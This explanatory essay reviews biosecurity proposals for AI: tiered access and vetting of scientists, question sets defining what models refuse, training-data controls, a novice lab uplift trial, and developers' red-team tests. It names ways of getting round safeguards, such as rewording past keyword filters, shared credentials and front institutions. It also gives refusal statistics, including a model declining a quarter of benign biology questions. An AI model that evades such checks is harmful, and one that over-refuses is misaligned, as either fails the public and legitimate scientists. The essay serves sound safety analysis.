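Carter and Butchello acknowledge that such checks favour established institutions, but say hosts should judge unusual cases flexibly. One of their interviewees wanted a human to make these decisions instead of an automated check. They also argue that an interface can widen access, because a free download is of little use to a laboratory without the processors or programmers to run it. This is a good argument for laboratories that want to use a tool, but a weaker one for those that want to inspect or modify the model. Some interfaces do let users fine-tune a model with their own data.

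The framework would also create work for the people who build the tools. A university group can now upload a model and move on. Under the framework, it might have to run a server and check applicants for years, even after the student who built the model has left. Carter and Butchello want research funders to pay for shared platforms to do this for many groups. Their interviewees expected such platforms to be expensive and said foreign scientists might avoid one run by the American government. Some scientists might also refuse to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts.

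Money may not be enough to persuade academics to adopt managed release. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees writes that it took years to get such committees to value open-source software, and that most still would not value a managed release as highly. Many journals and funders also require scientists to publish their data and tools openly. A young researcher who followed the framework could therefore have fewer publications and a lower chance of promotion, and the proposed server subsidies would not change that.

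### Institutions that vouch for scientists

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes moving much of the checking of users from developers to universities, hospitals, companies and other research institutions. It borrows the idea from banks, which must verify their customers' identities, refuse people on sanctions lists and watch for patterns that suggest money laundering.

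Supporters of checking users think that content filtering works poorly in biology. People can get round a keyword filter by rewording a request. A search for similarity to known pathogens can miss new designs, which may resemble nothing on the list. Software also cannot reliably predict from a sequence whether a protein would be toxic or make a microbe more dangerous. A developer might therefore fail to recognise a harmful design, but it can still find out who asked for it.

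Their first tier is **institutional gatekeeping**. Scientists apply through their employer, which confirms their identity and role and vouches for the planned use. The developer keeps a list of trusted institutions and sets stricter requirements for them when the model is riskier. It might look for a biosafety committee or a good compliance record, and it would refuse anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction for biological weapons offences.

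The second tier, **output screening**, compares the sequences the model generates with known pathogens and hazardous functions. A match can freeze the output until a person reviews it. For example, a user who said she was developing an influenza vaccine can continue if the output resembles a flu protein, because that fits her stated purpose, but the reviewer would investigate the same output if she had said she was studying mitochondria.

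**Behavioural monitoring**, the third tier, looks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated matches or work that drifts from the declared project. Here too, a human decides whether to suspend the account.

The second tier uses the same similarity searches that Feldman and colleagues call inadequate. They answer that a match only starts a review, so the search does not have to be accurate enough to make the decision. This deals with false positives, because a reviewer can clear the flu researcher. It helps much less with new designs, which may never produce a match to review. For those, the proposal depends mostly on the institution having vouched for the right person.

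Feldman and colleagues expect little extra work for scientists, who already need approval for grants and experiments. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, gives some reason to doubt this. She examined the public documents of 15 programmes that offer academics access to frontier AI, ten of which met her criteria, and followed the process at one American university. Between five and seven of the ten did not state who was liable. The public terms of eight or nine did not set out a clear way for someone who had won access to start using it without an institution's involvement. Lavinda calls the distance between winning access and using it the "authorization gap". Her study shows that a university asked to vouch for someone may not know what it is promising, though it does not measure how long scientists wait.

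Small institutions with no lawyers or biosafety committee would find this hardest. Under the proposal, a whole college could lose access if it repeatedly vouched for people who misused a model.

The proposal lets institutions sponsor people they do not employ, but Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of possible risk. That seems unfair, because a university might refuse over liability or paperwork without considering whether the person was dangerous. Feldman and colleagues also argue that people with no institution and no part in cutting-edge research have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. This is plausible for the most dangerous tools but much less so for an ordinary protein model.

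Developers would share a list of people and institutions whose access they had revoked, to stop banned users from moving to another company. This would make bans much more effective, but it would also make mistakes much more damaging, because a scientist wrongly banned by one company could lose access to every major tool. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each developer, so there would be no common body to correct the record.

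The system's proposers acknowledge that it has no effect on models that people run on their own computers. They also acknowledge that a state could set up a front institution to vouch for its agents, and that a working scientist could probe a model slowly enough to look normal. They expect the system to work best against people acting alone, and to make misuse easier to trace.

### Opening some topics to verified scientists

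General chatbots pose a different filtering problem, because people ask them questions in words. A developer can usually tell that a question is about growing a virus, even if it could not judge a newly designed protein, but it still has to decide which questions to refuse and for which users. Marshall and colleagues, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, developed BioTIER, a set of 542 test questions, partly to help with those decisions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions, and each question had to pass three rounds of review.

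The first set, Catastrophe Avoidance, has 249 questions on a very narrow range of subjects, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens or evade DNA screening. Marshall and colleagues would remove this material from training data and have models refuse to provide it to anyone, even verified scientists. They make an exception for specialists who test whether the removal worked.

Under the proposal, verified scientists with institutional oversight would get answers to a set of questions called Biomedical DURC, after "dual-use research of concern". Ordinary users would get a refusal. The set's 149 questions cover subjects such as detailed virus engineering methods and ways to measure how much of a pathogen a sample contains. Developers could still block these scientists' questions about particular organisms on the American government's list of dangerous agents.

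Models should answer the other 144 questions, on Related Biology, for any user. Some are deliberately close to the boundary, such as those asking for general or widely known facts about a risky subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that refused risky questions most reliably, answered only 76.3 per cent of this set, and its mistakes clustered near the boundary.

This division would help a virologist who needs laboratory advice but has no use for the catastrophic material. It would also limit the damage if vetting fails, because an impostor would still not get answers from the first set. But Marshall and colleagues concede that approved users may share their credentials, impostors may fake an affiliation, institutions differ in how well they supervise people, and an identity check does not verify intent. They propose only further work on these problems.

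### The arithmetic of vetting

Under all these proposals, stricter checks stop more attackers but also refuse more legitimate scientists. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a restricted model and 10 of them are malicious. A check rejects 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and 5 per cent of the rest. It stops nine attackers and admits one, but it also refuses about 500 legitimate applicants. Fewer than 2 per cent of the people it rejects are malicious.

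If only 1 applicant were malicious instead of 10, the check would still refuse about 500 legitimate people, but it would stop an average of 0.9 attackers instead of 9. The number of wrongful refusals for each attacker stopped would rise from about 56 to about 556. A developer could estimate its rate of wrongful refusals by reviewing a sample of them, but it has no good way to learn how many attackers apply. The proposals do not include real values for any of these numbers.

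The sum also gives every mistake equal weight. If an attacker could at worst use the tool to waste a laboratory's money, 500 refusals are far too many. If one attacker could start a pandemic, 500 refusals may be justified, and admitting even one attacker may still be unacceptable. Most of the refused scientists would lose some convenience, but one group might have been close to a vaccine.

The benefits and harms of vetting are greatest when the restricted model is much better than anything else available. If a similar open model is available to download, rejecting nine attackers delays them by only an afternoon. The 500 scientists can download it too, so they also lose less.

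Letting refused applicants apply once more could correct most wrongful refusals but nearly double the number of attackers admitted. If the second decision were independent of the first, about 475 of the 500 legitimate applicants refused the first time would get in. On average, 0.9 of the nine rejected attackers would also get in, bringing the expected total to 1.9. In practice the decisions would not be independent. A scientist without an institutional email address would fail twice for the same reason, while an attacker could learn from the first refusal and forge a better application. An appeal in which a person looks at new evidence should do better than a simple retry.

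Finally, the calculation assumes that attackers apply for access. Someone who borrows a colleague's password bypasses the check, so most of the proposals add monitoring after admission.

### Controls on training data

Vetting users cannot protect a model that is already open. A group of biosecurity researchers therefore proposes controlling the data used to train biological models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, presents the proposal. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with several of the same authors, describes it in more detail.

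The case for restricting data starts from evidence that certain data strongly affect what a model can do. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it then did worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2, a model of genomes, did badly on human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Some of the researchers making the case for restriction trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and its predictions about them improved. This supports the claim that the capability comes from the data. It also means that leaving data out of an open model is weak protection if anyone can find the data elsewhere and add them back.

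The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs. The name recalls the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| **BDL-0** | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| **BDL-1** | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on how much a user can download |
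| **BDL-2** | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity, hardware security keys and watermarks in the data |
| **BDL-3** | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure research environment |
| **BDL-4** | What makes variants of potentially pandemic human viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance and the strictest secure environment |

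In a secure research environment, also called a "trusted research environment", scientists run their code where the data are held and never receive a copy of the data. Suppose a team wants to train a model to predict which mutations help a human virus evade antibodies. These would probably be BDL-3 data. The team and its institution first sign an agreement that limits them to a project in the public interest. They log in with more than a password, and their code runs on an isolated machine that accepts no incoming internet connections and logs the work. Before any result leaves, people and software check it for dangerous sequences or instructions. The team could take away its accuracy figures, but the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material would have to stay in the environment.

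Health researchers already work like this. OpenSAFELY in England lets them analyse patient records that they cannot export, and an American system did the same for COVID-19 records. Bloomfield and colleagues treat these as proof that the approach can work at scale, but concede that nobody has shown it works for large AI training runs, which need far more computing power. Some of the proposed protections are also uncertain. For example, it may be very difficult or impossible to keep sensitive data hidden throughout a research project.

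An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules in the United States. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues insist on the time limit and the right of appeal because committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, can take months over requests for genetic data, and scientists have found some decisions arbitrary. The rules would bind companies as well as scientists with government grants. Congress would pay for a shared secure environment so that small laboratories would not have to pay to build their own, and usage fees would help keep it running.

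The proposal covers only new data. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that removing existing information from the internet would probably fail and could harm public health. She argues that scientists have yet to generate most of the data that future models will need. But if existing sequences are enough, controls on new data will achieve little. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. In that case, they say, they would have to revise their levels.

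The scheme has a serious problem during an outbreak, when scientists everywhere need data on a new virus at once. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), the same University of Virginia academic argues that the rules might have restricted much of the early work on the virus, including studies of how its spike protein binds to human cells. Under the companion paper's definitions, even the first genome, which scientists shared openly on 10 January 2020, would have counted as at least BDL-1.

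Bloomfield and colleagues foresaw the objection and would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. The blogger replies that in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how significant the outbreak was. An exception that starts automatically, for example when health authorities report the first cluster of cases, would be faster, but it would open the data before anyone knew how dangerous the virus was.

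Support for data controls in general is also broader than support for this framework. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but according to the companion paper, they endorsed data controls in general, after a conference in 2025. Yassif, who signed their statement, says it is still an open question whether controls should cover only human pathogens or a wider range of data.

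If data controls worked, they could make some restrictions on models unnecessary. Developers could more safely publish a model trained without viral data, because an attacker would struggle to get the data needed to retrain it. That would suit the academics who want to release their work openly, but it depends on other countries adopting similar rules, since anyone could use a database that one country left open.

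### What people have tried

Several parts of these proposals have long been used outside AI. DNA companies screen their customers, and the operators of genome databases decide who may see human data. In the United States, federal rules require laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens to control access, and the government conducts background assessments. Feldman and colleagues use this last system as a precedent for making institutions responsible.

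There is much less experience with managed access to biological AI tools and their data. Carter and Butchello studied six organisations that had introduced it or were considering it, and three were still working out their rules. A small foundation already gives approved partners access to datasets for training AI, through a password and a personal key. It restricts access mainly so that contributors can publish first, and it has mostly dealt with people it already knows, so its experience offers little guidance on vetting strangers.

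An American national laboratory is much stricter with its detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the United States. Only federal agencies can request results, and they never use the model themselves. The laboratory's staff run each scenario and explain the results in briefings. This prevents users from copying or misusing the model directly, but every request takes staff time and a great deal of computing, so it would be hard to serve thousands of scientists this way. The group also has trouble publishing its work.

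*BioFirewall* (2026) presents working software that screens genetic designs and sets levels of access based on the design's risk and the user's verified legitimacy. The software never unlocks designs in the highest-risk category for any user. It refused none of the 288 legitimate plans in a test, so the rate of false refusals is probably below about 1 per cent for plans of that kind. However, the plans came from only three templates, so real research would be a harder test. The software has an interface for a service that verifies users, but someone else would have to provide that service.

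The data levels and the Pathogen Data Board are still only proposals. *Know Your Scientist* says developers could adopt its system immediately through their terms of service, but the complete system is also still a proposal. OpenAI already asks organisations to vouch for their staff, which resembles the system's first tier, but there is no shared list of banned users. SecureBio has tested real models with the BioTIER questions, but its access policy remains a recommendation. OpenAI's special access programme comes close to that policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative plans to define its risk levels more precisely and build a platform to demonstrate managed access.

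The most ambitious plan belongs to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen describe a system of AI agents that would help with tasks from tracking pathogens to designing vaccines and preparing regulatory documents. The plan closely follows the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework, which Carter co-wrote, and applies stricter checks to users of riskier data or tools. The same access system would protect patient data and commercial secrets, so CEPI would not need a separate procedure for biosecurity. Another AI agent might monitor the system for suspicious activity.

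CEPI wants responsible users anywhere in the world to have access, especially in an emergency, and intends to set clear, objective criteria in advance. Participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 asked that decisions about trusted institutions take account of local circumstances. These aims are in tension, because a rule that reviewers can apply quickly and identically everywhere leaves little room for local circumstances. CEPI has not yet published a solution, and technical development of the system is only beginning.

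## Experiments and surveys on the risk of misuse

Vetting is worth its cost only if AI would otherwise give attackers substantial uplift. Most of the evidence on this comes from written tests, which cannot show whether a person could carry out the instructions in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tried to find out with a randomised trial. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

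### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues recruited people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields. An independent statistician assigned them at random to two groups:

- **The AI group** (77 people) could use the internet and all the frontier models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers.
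- **The internet group** (76 people) could use search engines, videos, textbooks and databases, and could read online forums but not post in them. Filters blocked AI tools.

All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. Then, from June to August 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them only safety and set goals without explaining the methods. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

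The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a harmless type common in gene therapy. The main outcome was how many people completed the middle three tasks, which together resemble the way scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

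Very few people completed all three, with or without AI.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three core tasks** | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| **Cell culture, everyone** | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| **Cell culture, regular attenders only** | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
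| **Core tasks, pooled estimate** | | | 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) |
| **A typical task of this kind, pooled estimate** | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The interval for the core tasks is reasonably consistent with AI having cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6, so the trial does not show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, while a separate panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting one that tripled them.

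Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned to do before seeing the results. The last two rows of the table show the model's estimates. The estimate for the core tasks means that, of 1,000 similar novices with a similar laboratory, about 66 would succeed with the internet alone and about 87 with AI as well, though the true figure with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 155. Whether 21 extra successes would matter depends on how many people try and what they are trying to make.

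The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among regular attenders, the difference in success rates was statistically significant. This is only moderate evidence, because Hong and colleagues compared several tasks in two sets of participants, and one significant result could be due to chance. But the AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps in the last four tasks, which suggests that AI helped people start and keep going, even if it rarely helped them finish.

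The DNA assembly task shows why AI did not help more. The models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have caught these errors, but the novices often could not. Novices who used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture than those who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

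The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. An attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and supplies and combine the tasks. But participants could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help, and the trial ended after eight weeks. A determined group could take longer and divide the work.

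The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. Hong and colleagues registered their main measures in advance. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but before they knew which participants belonged to which group.

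### Why the result may not hold for later models

The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was added only for about the last two weeks. Models have since become much better at biology tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that arise in laboratory work. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the best model in the original study of this test scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1 per cent. By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 58 per cent.

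A novice with Mythos might still fail in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose models partly for their good results on the same test, and most of the novices in their trial still failed. A better reason to expect a different result is that the obstacles those novices faced may be shrinking. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology-specific systems that make far fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, a task the models in the trial handled poorly. People are also getting more practice at using AI.

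Robots may also take over some of the manual work. The review describes one robotic system that grew cells about as well as people do by hand, and an experiment in which a script written by o4-mini-high, a small OpenAI model, directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. A novice with such equipment would need less of the skill that participants in the trial lacked, but so far few people outside well-funded laboratories have the equipment.

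Other studies suggest that AI helps more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. An OpenAI study with 100 participants found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4 when people answered questions about biological threats, and a team at RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans made with and without AI. But in a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The studies used different tasks, so their results do not show a trend across models. The mixed results also make it risky to apply a null result from one kind of work to another.

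In a later analysis cited in the review, researchers also argue that the lack of hands-on skill is an overstated barrier, and report that current frontier models can give accurate guidance on producing a live virus. If so, the models have overcome one of the problems in the trial, but it would take another trial with current models to find out how many novices could follow that guidance. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

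### What developers test before release

Marshall and colleagues call uplift studies expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Anthropic released three major models in the ten weeks between 1 September and 9 November 2026, so an eight-week laboratory trial of each was hardly practical. Developers mostly use faster tests instead and compare the results with thresholds they set themselves.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the report on testing that accompanied their release, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons:

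- **CB-1, known weapons:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2, new weapons:** the model can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. With it, a well-funded team could do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

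CB-1 covers how many people could do something that experts already can, while CB-2 covers whether a capable group could do something that almost nobody can.

**Expert red-teaming**, in which specialists deliberately try to get dangerous help from a model, provides the most direct evidence on CB-2. Anthropic's panel mostly used a version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed. The experts scored the model's uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights that only a few world-leading experts could provide). The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model provided information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

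The experts praised the model's literature reviews and high-level planning but found its judgement poor. Its plans were optimistic, it understated practical obstacles until challenged, and it sometimes gave figures that were only guesses. Experts tended to catch such errors, but less knowledgeable users carried them forward, much as Hong's novices had. Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to attempt a design, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

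**Automated tests** gave more alarming results. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, above the company's 0.80 threshold for notable capability. It also did well on two tests from Dyno Therapeutics, the gene-therapy company that helped OpenAI test GPT-Rosalind. In one, it matched the top human participants at predicting and designing RNA sequences. In the other, it predicted whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble, and outperformed a standard protein model without using specialised software. It did worse at designing DNA that could get past the screening of orders, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the scores reflect biological success.

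Anthropic calls the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging risk. A model that cannot predict what a sequence does probably cannot design a new weapon, so a low score is reassuring. A high score means only that the model meets one of many requirements for designing one. Anthropic's models now get high scores on most of these tests, so the company has to rely on human judgement to assess their risk.

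**An exercise with biologists and AI experts** tested whether AI lets generalists do specialists' work. Anthropic and the firm Frontier Design Group gave five teams 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists.

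The specialist teams scored slightly higher than the generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group conclude that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The exercise supports that conclusion only weakly, because there were five teams and none worked without AI. It also ended with a written plan, so it did not test whether the plans would protect a plant.

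### Where Anthropic placed its models

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it admits that it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold. It judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 because the model rarely has original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresents published findings and makes impractical plans. Anthropic is slightly less confident in this judgement because the version without safeguards may have shown some of these faults more strongly than the released model.

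Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also placed that model above CB-1 and below CB-2. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented a stronger model, which the company still judged to be below CB-2.

The CB-1 label is a precaution taken without a new trial, and it does not contradict the laboratory trial. Both concern people with little training, but the trial used models more than a year older than Mythos 5.1. The tests that Anthropic lists specifically for CB-1 are all automated. Anthropic is also cautious about CB-2. It put Mythos 5.1 below that threshold, but restricts the model's help with dual-use biology more tightly than it did for weaker models such as Opus 5.

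A threshold also does not determine exactly how strict the safeguards should be. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change to Fable 5 in August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests.

Other developers use different scales. According to Marshall and colleagues, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro did reach a lower "alert threshold", and the company added precautions for both models. Those models have since been superseded. The labels are also hard to compare, because each company chose its own tests and set its own thresholds.

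### Would the tests catch a sudden rise?

In his review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but doubts that Anthropic's methods would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance. Each model does slightly better than the last, and Anthropic decides whether the improvement is enough to reach CB-2. Mowshowitz asks what score would have led to a different decision.

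The results he quotes for Mythos 5.2 are hard to interpret. Anthropic repeated its exercise with two new scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without AI. Yet no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model was saving people a lot of time on plans that the graders did not think would work. It is not clear whether Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if feasibility rose to 6.

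In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz also objects to the threshold itself. A model crossed the older version if it could significantly help people to develop new weapons, whereas it crosses the current one if it can replace scarce experts. He calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and therefore a weakening of Anthropic's policy. The policy describes the change as a revision, but the Claude Opus 4.8 system card called it a clarification. His objection has merit because a model could help a weapons programme in many ways without replacing its best scientist, for instance by letting a mediocre team work several times faster.

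In Anthropic's favour, models still score below the top of the experts' scales, so the scales could still show an improvement. A model that began to offer original and workable ideas, which the reviewers look for, should get 4s for uplift and much higher marks for feasibility. Anthropic also tests several versions of a model during training, so it has more than one chance to notice a change before release.

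I would expect this to work better for a large jump than for a moderate one.

With only three chemists scoring the same model so differently, a one-point rise could simply reflect who was on the panel. Performance could also jump after release if somebody found a better way to use an existing model. Anthropic found that better prompts and surrounding software partly corrected the faults of Mythos 5.1, although it still lacked original ideas. A single test before release would miss any such improvement.

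### How many risky tools are already open

The developers' tests cover a few general-purpose models. Specialised biological tools are far more numerous, and most come from groups that do not publish system cards. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* surveys these tools. Webster and colleagues produced it in 2025 for RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

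Webster and colleagues first identified 1,107 tools from 76 countries. Developers had released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The team then chose 57 state-of-the-art tools and assessed in detail what each one can do, how someone could misuse it, how easy it is to obtain and how mature the technology is.

Of the 57 tools, 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component. The survey is also the source of the figure Bengio and colleagues cite, that 61.5 per cent of the riskiest tools are fully open, which is based on a small number of tools. Given the total of 57, the figure must be 8 out of 13 or the same proportion of 26, 39 or 52. If it was 8 out of 13, reclassifying one tool would change it by several percentage points.

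The survey also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was. This is probably its most important result for access policy, because it suggests that developers were not restricting the more dangerous tools any more than the others. Many developers may never have assessed the danger. The 57 tools were chosen for their quality, so the percentages do not describe all 1,107. Assessors scored the potential for misuse by judgement, without testing what novices or experts could make with the tools.

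The risk of misuse also depends on how far a tool's output is from a working pathogen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes several achievements: predicting what a protein does, improving an existing sequence, designing a new protein, generating a whole genome, building a living organism from it, and building a hazardous one. Scientists have used the Evo genome models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory proof that it works. A new sequence is not necessarily dangerous, since a pathogen also has to spread, cause disease and survive the body's defences.

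Marshall and colleagues' 2026 taxonomy classifies knowledge instead of tools. Its three sets of questions range from catastrophic material to ordinary biology and cover viruses, bacteria, toxins, prions, fungi and parasites, including threats to crops and livestock. Each question is rated by the estimated skill of the person who might ask it, so a developer could see whether its model mainly refuses beginners' questions while answering those only an expert would think of.

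### From capability to harm

An attacker has to obtain a tool, get useful help from it and turn that help into something physical. The Global Risk Index covers the first step, the developers' tests cover the second, and the novice trial covers part of the third. A high score at one step can matter very little if people fail at the next, as most of the novices did.

None of these studies tests whether vetting users reduces harm. The trial compared unrestricted AI with no AI, and all its participants were volunteers doing harmless work. A third group using the public version of a model, with safeguards on, would have shown how much uplift the restrictions remove. A developer could test the vetting itself by hiring people to apply with false credentials and counting how many get in. The developer still would not know how many real attackers, once refused, would give up rather than download an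 open model.

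## Clinical studies of medical agents with selected partners

Only studies with patients can answer the main question about a medical agent, which is whether it helps or harms them. Google has worked towards such studies in stages, choosing its partners at each one. Its researchers first tested their agents on people acting as patients, then tried one on real patients at a Boston hospital, and in February 2026 announced a randomised trial across the United States.

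### Actors before patients

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system from Google that interviews patients by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. In early tests, trained actors described invented illnesses to AMIE and to primary care doctors, and AMIE's diagnoses were at least as good as the doctors'. But the doctors also had to use text chat, which is not how they normally practise (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*).

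Google still uses simulations to test new abilities. Feng (2026), in *China Science Daily*, described one in which AMIE and 21 general practitioners managed 100 invented cases over several visits. AMIE matched the doctors overall and followed clinical guidelines more closely. Its closer adherence to guidelines is less impressive because the researchers designed the cases to reflect British guidance and built AMIE to consult guidelines. In August, Palepu (2026) presented video consultations, also in simulated settings, in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*.

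A simulation cannot injure anybody and lets researchers give a doctor and an AI system the same case. But an actor playing a patient knows which illness to portray and answers accordingly. Real patients may be frightened, forget their medicines, or book an appointment about one problem when they want to discuss another.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital, tried AMIE in its primary care practice from April to November 2025. The patients had booked an urgent appointment for a single complaint, and clinic staff had decided that these patients did not need emergency care. Each patient chatted with AMIE from a computer at home up to five days before the appointment.

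AMIE asked about the patient's complaint and chose further questions to distinguish between the diagnoses it was considering. It then summarised its understanding so the patient could correct it, and offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The clinic sent the doctor a transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up, but the researchers kept this for later comparison and did not show it to the patient or the doctor.

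Seven specialists in internal medicine supervised the chats, and one of them watched each chat live while the patient shared a screen over a video call. The supervisor had to stop the chat if somebody was in immediate danger, if the AI caused the patient significant distress, if the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After the chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes.

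Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 also attended their appointment. Seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the study's rules, and system failures ended five more chats. In the other two, the patient had booked for a different reason but wanted help with a pregnancy or a mental health problem, both of which the study excluded. An agent approved for only some complaints would also see such patients in ordinary use, so it would need a reliable way to recognise them and hand them over.

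### No safety stops, but several corrections

The supervisors stopped none of the 98 chats on safety grounds. This is encouraging, but the study was too small to rule out a fairly common problem. If every chat has the same probability *p* of needing a stop, the probability of seeing no stops is (1 − *p*)^98. This falls to 5 per cent, the usual cut-off, when *p* is about 3 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of anything from zero to about 3 per cent, or up to about 300 stops in 10,000 chats.

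If the true rate were 1 per cent, there would still be no stops among 98 patients about 37 per cent of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 chats without a stop.

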